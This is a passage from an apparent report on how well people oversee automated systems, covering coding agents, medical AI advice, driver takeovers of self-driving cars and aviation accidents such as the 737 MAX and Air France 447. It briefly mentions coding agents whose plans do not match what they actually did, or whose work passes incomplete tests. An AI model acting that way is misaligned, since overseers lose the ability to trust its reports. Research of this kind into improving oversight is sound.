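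Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more errors. Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished success from failure, which is discouraging for attempts to monitor an overseer's judgement with sensors.

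The tasks were short, and the researchers planted the defects. Participants fixed the refund error and the other silent failures at rates ranging from 75% for the billing task to 8% for the hardest task. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends partly on which six defects the researchers chose.

### How developers check agents at work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes similar habits outside the laboratory. In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. They found four forms of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it as it runs, and reviewing the result.

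Watching was rare. Most developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. A few noticed trouble indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long. The developers talked most about the review, where they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done. This fails if the agent departs from a good plan.
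- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This fails if the tests leave out a requirement, as the automatic check did with refunds.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes. This finds a strange file name more easily than a wrong condition in line 40.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, and admitted "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

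The last shortcut is the most worrying for oversight, because people use it when they are least able to find an error. It is also the hardest to give up, because an agent is especially useful for work that its user can't do alone.

The interview findings should be read with some caution, because 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at the same large technology company as the interviewers, and people may describe their habits as better or worse than they are. The study does not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. The shortcuts may be reasonable for a prototype that nobody will use. Some developers were much stricter with important code, and one reported reading and approving every line because colleagues would ask exactly how the code worked.

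### Explanations and confidence scores

The EDPS recommends that systems give operators confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision. The experiments suggest that both can help, but that either can also make a wrong output more convincing.

In the antidepressant study, clinicians scored lowest when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation that listed features of the patient's history. They scored 0.262 with that explanation, 0.298 with no explanation and 0.327 with experts' rules of thumb. Only the first score was reliably below the 0.357 they achieved alone, and the differences between the explanations could be chance. A plausible reason for the low score is that a statement that the model considered the patient's insomnia is true whether the drug is right or wrong, so the clinician can't use it to test the recommendation.

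A different kind of explanation improved diagnosis in a 2026 experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. According to the summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. They improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it gave a list of possible conditions (a differential diagnosis), they were at greater risk of following wrong advice. Perhaps radiologists can check each step against the scan, whereas a list mainly shows that the model generated several possibilities.

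This fits the finding in *Trusting the Tool* that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the housing case, the officer cannot easily check the explanation "income above limit", whereas "counted €6,000 paid on 3 March as income for March" gives the officer a reason to ask what the €6,000 was for.

A confidence score is useful only if it tends to be lower for wrong outputs. In the antidepressant study, the top recommendation had a predicted success score between 0.70 and 0.80 whether it was right or wrong, so the score looked informative but could not help clinicians decide which advice to reject.

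*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with scores from outside the system. The researchers randomly divided 72 physicians with AI training into two groups, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light. The rating averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families.

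The group with the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot separate the traffic light's effect from that of the general accuracy figure. The light is likely to mislead when all the models share a mistake, because a physician who sees green has one more reason to accept the wrong output.

### Deciding first and looking for independent evidence

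People who form their own view before they see the system's answer have something to compare it with, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains. The physicians who advised on skin disease had all chosen an answer first, yet they gave up a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. Deciding first can also make people stubborn. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they did not adopt the model's answer in 61 of 171 cases.

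Whether people make their own judgement before or after seeing the system's output may matter less than one would expect. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians made better diagnoses with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it first or used it for a second opinion. An officer who works out every claim before opening the program's decision also saves no time by having the program, so an office could probably do this only for a sample or for the most serious decisions.

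Independent evidence, unlike confidence, can settle a disagreement about whether an output is wrong. One programmer noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, and wrote a test for it, which the code failed. An agent asked to check its own work may only repeat the assumption that caused the error. Some of the interviewed developers asked a second agent and felt safer when the two agreed, but the agents' agreement is little evidence that the output is right if both misread the same ambiguous instruction.

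### Training that includes failures

General training about AI does not seem to be enough. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped at all.

Familiarity with machine learning can also make people reject advice without making them better at judging it. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% of the time for those who were not familiar at all. They were also more confident and less accurate. Two-thirds of the recommendations were right, so rejecting nearly all of them was a poor strategy.

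Seeing particular failures looks more promising. After the programmers saw the results of their first three tasks, they recognised 54% of the silent failures in the next three, up from 31%. They were no more likely to make extra checks (about 91% of cases in both rounds), but they seem to have chosen them better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. One participant also said the results had made them suspect a trap, which is natural in an experiment but may not last in an office.

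Suspicion may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent failures that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the pattern holds, training should teach the officer what back-pay errors look like, because general distrust may not last beyond the next correct refusal.

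### What makes an error visible

The same people, using the same agent, fixed three-quarters of the defects in one programming task and almost none in another. How easily people can spot an error therefore depends heavily on the task, and an organisation can learn a good deal about this before it appoints anyone to oversee the system.

People can best tell that an output is wrong when they have a standard that does not come from the system. For example, a refund has to cancel a charge, regardless of how the agent's code handles it. People defer more to an output as it becomes harder to confirm independently, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Unfair outputs are hard to recognise because people may not agree on a standard of fairness, as with the hiring program that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss. Some unfairness also cannot be seen in a single decision.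 If a program rejects one qualified woman, that may be an ordinary mistake, and only a comparison across hundreds of applicants would show a pattern.

People can find out which of their suspicions were justified if they get prompt feedback, as programmers do by running their code. The physicians in the skin-disease study never learned whether the model had been right, and the Joint Research Centre's participants complained that they lacked such feedback in their work. An overseer who doesn't get it can work for years without getting better at recognising errors.

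People also do better when they know something that the system does not, as the child-welfare hotline staff did when they had heard the call. Many experiments remove this advantage. Gaudeul and colleagues gave the AI the same facts about each applicant that the professionals saw, although the professionals believed that their strength lay in judging an applicant's particular situation. Such experiments may therefore underestimate how well overseers do when they have their own sources of information. A benefits officer who can telephone the claimant and ask about the €6,000 is far more likely to find the error than one who, like those professionals, sees only the information that the program used.

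## Whether there is time and skill left to take over

A benefits officer who finds the €6,000 error on Tuesday can hold back a refusal letter due to go out on Friday, and could probably still reverse the decision the week after. The driver on the motorway with the shifted lanes has only a few seconds, and may still hit the barrier after recognising the problem a second too late.

### A time budget at 130 km/h

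The time available to an overseer runs from the first sign that something is wrong to the last moment when acting still helps. In that time, the overseer has to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and start acting.

Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h, about 36 metres per second, when a barrier across its lane comes into view 250 metres ahead. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, would stop the car in about 82 metres. That leaves the driver 168 metres, or 4.7 seconds, to start braking.

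| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the car is heading for the barrier | 1.5 s | 54 m |
| Understanding that it will not correct itself | 1.5 s | 54 m |
| Deciding to brake | 0.5 s | 18 m |
| Moving a foot to the pedal and pressing it | 0.5 s | 18 m |
| Braking to a standstill | 4.5 s | 82 m |
| Total | 8.5 s | 226 m |

The times for the first four steps are invented, but the distances follow from the speed. This driver stops 24 metres short of the barrier. If the driver takes one second longer to understand the situation, the car hits the barrier at about 50 km/h. At half the speed, the same 250 metres would give the driver almost 13 seconds, because the car takes twice as long to cover each metre and needs a quarter of the distance to stop.

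### How long drivers take after a request

A request to intervene gives the driver an unmistakable first cue. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested how early that request has to come. They put 32 people in a BMW simulator in which the car drove itself at up to 120 km/h, told them the system was flawless and gave them an absorbing visual task. After about a quarter of an hour, the vehicle in front swerved, revealing an accident that blocked the lane. A tone and an icon then signalled the driver to take over, either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would reach the accident. A comparison group drove the same route manually and got no warning.

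| Average | 5 seconds available | 7 seconds available |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the driver braked, after automated driving | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Time until the driver steered, after automated driving | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, in the comparison group | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with the longer warning used about half of the extra two seconds before they braked. They still braked or swerved about three times as hard as people who had been driving all along. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a successful takeover could have ended in a collision if a car had been in the blind spot. The groups were small, with 28 takeovers analysed, and the difference in acceleration between the two warnings could be due to chance, but the difference from manual driving is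 much clearer.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when no emergency forces them to hurry, as before a planned motorway exit. Their 26 participants either read a newspaper or monitored the system in a simulator, and took control when the car prompted them. They were travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, the car would travel about 800 metres during the slowest takeover. Participants who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

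Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should allow for the whole range of drivers rather than the average one. Eriksson warned that a lead time of seven seconds, which some studies of emergencies had suggested, could make people swerve or brake harshly unnecessarily. However, a driver who takes 25 seconds without a deadline might take only five with a deadline, so the slowest times do not show how quickly those drivers could have taken over.

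*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction between ability and motivation. It combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Studies that compared two conditions directly showed several notable differences.

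| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | 0.29 s longer |
| Receiving a request, compared with none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |

At 130 km/h, the driver holding a phone would travel about 48 metres further before taking over. That is a good reason to let people watch films only on the car's own screen.

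Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide how much time is safe. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, and the averages leave out people who never responded. Collisions also depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. If takeover times averaged 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 4 drivers in 1,000 would need more than 7 seconds on a bell curve, compared with about 21 in 1,000 on a log-normal curve, which is commonly used for skewed data.

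### From touching the wheel to driving well

A sensor can easily detect a hand on the wheel, but drivers touch the wheel early in a takeover, so the sensor would indicate that they were back in control well before the car was safe. *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* describes an experiment in which the car drifted 1.5 metres off course before signalling the driver to take over. Drivers with nothing else to do touched the wheel after about 1.3 seconds but took about 4.2 seconds to bring the car back to a safe position. Those who had been reading the news took almost 5 seconds to do so.

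*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) divides a takeover into three phases: reaction, control and recovery. If the time budget covers only the reaction, the driver has no time left to steer around an obstacle.

Liang and colleagues therefore define the budget as the takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies they compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make their first deliberate input, and researchers recommended budgets that left a further 6 seconds. To give the driver the full 8.65 seconds at 130 km/h, a car would have to detect the problem more than 300 metres ahead. The 6 seconds are only a rough guide, because some studies judged success by collisions and others by comfort.

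Without a takeover request, the driver must also notice that they need to act. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), people supervising a car that steered itself made their first relevant manoeuvre later than people driving manually, and came closer to a collision.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and waited

A supervising driver who sees an obstacle can't tell from that alone whether to act, because a car that works properly also drives towards obstacles for a while before it brakes or steers. This can be dangerous. In test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later went through the videos to find out when each driver reacted, and reported the results in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

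The participants sat in a Volvo that seemed to drive itself, though a safety driver secretly controlled it from the back seat. The researchers told them beforehand that the system had limits and might not respond to objects in the lane, and that they had to intervene when necessary. Sixty of them had classroom training on this. The car then followed another vehicle for half an hour at up to 70 km/h without making a mistake. Drivers who looked away too long received reminders, and 30 of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

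At the end, a large garbage bag or an inflatable car was in the lane. The object was visible over a crest about 11 seconds ahead, then disappeared behind the leading vehicle. About 3 seconds before impact, that vehicle swerved and revealed the object again. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 |
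| High trust that the car would handle the obstacle | 46 | 21 |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Holding the wheel made no detectable difference to the number of crashes or to how early people steered, but trust made a large difference. Drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same time, more than 7 seconds before reaching the object. But those with low trust typically steered 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and those with high trust only 1.1 seconds before. A third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, and none of them braked. Almost all of them (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

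These drivers mostly failed after seeing the hazard but before deciding to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people judge danger partly by how fast an object grows in their field of view, and that someone who expects the car to brake lets the object grow larger before acting. Waiting is reasonable if the car nearly always brakes, but the driver learns that it won't only once it has passed the point where it should have braked.

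At 130 km/h, a car that always braked hard at the last possible moment would start 82 metres before the obstacle. A driver who waited for that moment and needed one second to react would hit the obstacle at more than 85 km/h. If the car normally braked gently, at 4 metres per second squared, it would start 163 metres away. A driver who noticed there that it hadn't started braking would still have 2.3 seconds before hard braking became necessary. The driver of an automated car that normally brakes early can therefore tell sooner when it has failed to brake.

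The experiment may exaggerate how long people would wait on a public road. Participants knew they were in a study, with a test leader in the car, and may have assumed nobody would let them come to harm. They also rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an inflatable car without braking may explain it by saying they trusted the system. Even so, half an hour of good performance outweighed an explicit explanation of what the car could not do.

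A warning that the car was not going to act might have prevented many of the crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues expect this but did not test it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers also make assumptions about how quickly people will recognise a fault. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so if that sensor was wrong, it would push the nose down repeatedly while the aircraft was flying normally.

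Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the movement, recognise it as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they had learned to handle, and cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. Federal guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds, according to the final report of the US House of Representatives' transport committee, published in September 2020. The committee also found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had called the outcome catastrophic. MCAS could move the stabiliser for a little over nine seconds at a time, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would have faced the full movement, while a four-second response would have interrupted it less than halfway through.

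The NTSB examined the assumption in a safety recommendation report in September 2019. When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to interpret several conflicting symptoms rather than the single clear one in the simulator.

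Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The crew had noticed that the nose kept dropping and knew how to raise it, but they did not identify the cause. Their manuals did not mention MCAS.

Boeing had told airlines about the fault before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off in March 2019. The crew recognised it and cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as prescribed, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently could not turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser manually. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

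The EDPS attributes the two crashes partly to overreliance on automation, along with poor training and a lack of transparency. Overreliance doesn't fit the Lion Air crew, who could hardly have relied on a program they had never heard of. Boeing, though, relied too much on pilots whose response it had tested under easier conditions.

### Air France Flight 447

The crew of Air France Flight 447 had far more time to take over than a motorway driver has. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in its final report of July 2012. On 1 June 2009, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later.

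The co-pilots noticed the disconnection at once, and one of them took manual control within seconds. Over the next minute, he pulled the nose up and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet, losing speed. It then stalled, meaning the wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The flight computers would normally have prevented this whatever the pilot did, but without reliable airspeed readings they had switched to a mode that lacked this protection.

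Correct airspeed readings returned in about a minute, so the original fault was over long before the crash. But the crew no longer understood what the aircraft was doing. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. When the captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the co-pilots could not explain the situation to him.

The warning then became misleading, and the crew never identified the stall. The computers treated airspeeds below 60 knots as invalid and silenced the stall warning, although the stall was getting worse. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. To someone who did not know the reason, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the stall and raising it would have seemed to end it.

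The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. In that procedure, the crew hold a set nose angle and engine power, which keeps the aircraft flying safely while they work out what is wrong. A longer warning would probably not have helped the co-pilots much, because they needed something safe to do before they understood the fault, and they had never practised it in those conditions.

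### Loss of skill

The Air France co-pilots may never have had the skill they needed, rather than having lost it. Evidence of loss has to come from people who could once do the work unaided. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 such airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

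If this holds more widely, Bainbridge was right that skills fade without practice, but the ability to anticipate events fades more than the manual skills people usually worry about. A driver who has not steered for months will probably still know how to steer, but may be slower to judge what other drivers are about to do.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the work of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the AI was introduced, they used it for some patients and not for others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

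Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The difference of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. If it reflects a real loss, doctors working without the AI would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

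The study cannot establish that the AI caused the drop. Nobody randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without it, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not correct for. The centres also performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found before the centres introduced it. This suggests that something else had also changed, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients.

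Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen, much as the drivers in the Volvo waited for the car to brake. That habit might disappear after a few weeks of working alone, but the study did not follow the doctors long enough to show whether it did.

### Practice drills

In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, people took back control one second faster the second time. In the worked example at 130 km/h, a driver who reacts one second later hits the barrier at 50 km/h instead of stopping short of it. But the second takeover usually came in the same experiment, when people partly expected it. In a handful of studies, being able to anticipate the request was enough to make takeovers about half a second faster, so some of the benefit of practice may disappear when the next request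 comes after six months without one.

Drills can also become too familiar. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall, first as they knew them from training and then unexpectedly. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied greatly from one pilot to another. A drill that pilots expect mostly gives them practice in acting, the last of the four steps, and leaves out the noticing and understanding that failed on Flight 447.

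Fernández Llorca and Gómez expect that overseeing automated vehicles will require new skills, some learned beforehand and others through use. It seems worth teaching drivers what it feels like when the car does not respond. The Volvo drivers had heard in a classroom that this could happen and still waited. A supervised drive in which the car steered towards a foam obstacle might change their expectations more, though the experiment did not test this.

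Some drivers will remain better at taking over than others, even with practice. *Highly automated driving* (2025) reports that working memory best predicted whether a driver avoided a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Of these, only driving experience clearly comes with practice, so a manufacturer cannot assume that every customer will learn to take over as well as its test drivers.

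Doctors and benefits officers can do drills as part of their ordinary work. If a doctor performs one colonoscopy in five without AI, the doctor keeps practising the skill and the clinic can measure it regularly. The patients examined without AI lose whatever benefit it would have given them, so this is easier to justify where AI adds little to what an experienced doctor finds alone.

### Longer warnings

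Liang and colleagues report that outcomes improve when drivers get more warning time than they need, but get worse if the warning comes much too early. Drivers who receive a request long before they can see any reason for it may take it for a false alarm. The recommended warning times Liang and colleagues found ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In one study they cite, seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. In another, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

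Liang and colleagues would therefore have the car predict how long its driver will need to take over, and time its warning to match. Someone holding a phone in heavy traffic would get an earlier request than someone watching an empty road. This seems sensible, but it requires the car to predict both the road and the driver correctly. If it overestimates how alert the driver is, it would give the warning too late.

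Manufacturers can give drivers more time to respond to a silent failure by limiting the car's speed or by making it brake early and gently, so that drivers notice sooner if it fails to brake. A longer warning does not help in these cases because the system gives no warning.

### Safe default states

Point (e) of Article 14(4) refers to halting a system in a safe state. A safe default goes further, because the system reaches that state by itself if nobody acts. For example, UN rules require a Level 3 car to stop if its driver ignores a request to take over, which protects even a driver who is asleep. But stopping can also be dangerous, because drivers on a fast motorway may not notice a car standing in its lane in time to avoid it.

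An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but its designers can still choose how it responds to bad data. After the two crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It also activates only once for each event and can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column. These changes make pilots' reaction speed matter less, which is probably a better use of effort than trying to train every crew to respond in four seconds.

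Delay can be a simpler default for many decisions about people. If a refusal of housing support takes effect only after ten working days, and any existing support continues in the meantime, the officer or the claimant has those ten days to find a mistake. The office will spend money supporting some people who turn out not to qualify. Unlike the car's stop, delay does not depend on the system detecting a fault, so it also gives people time to catch a silent failure.
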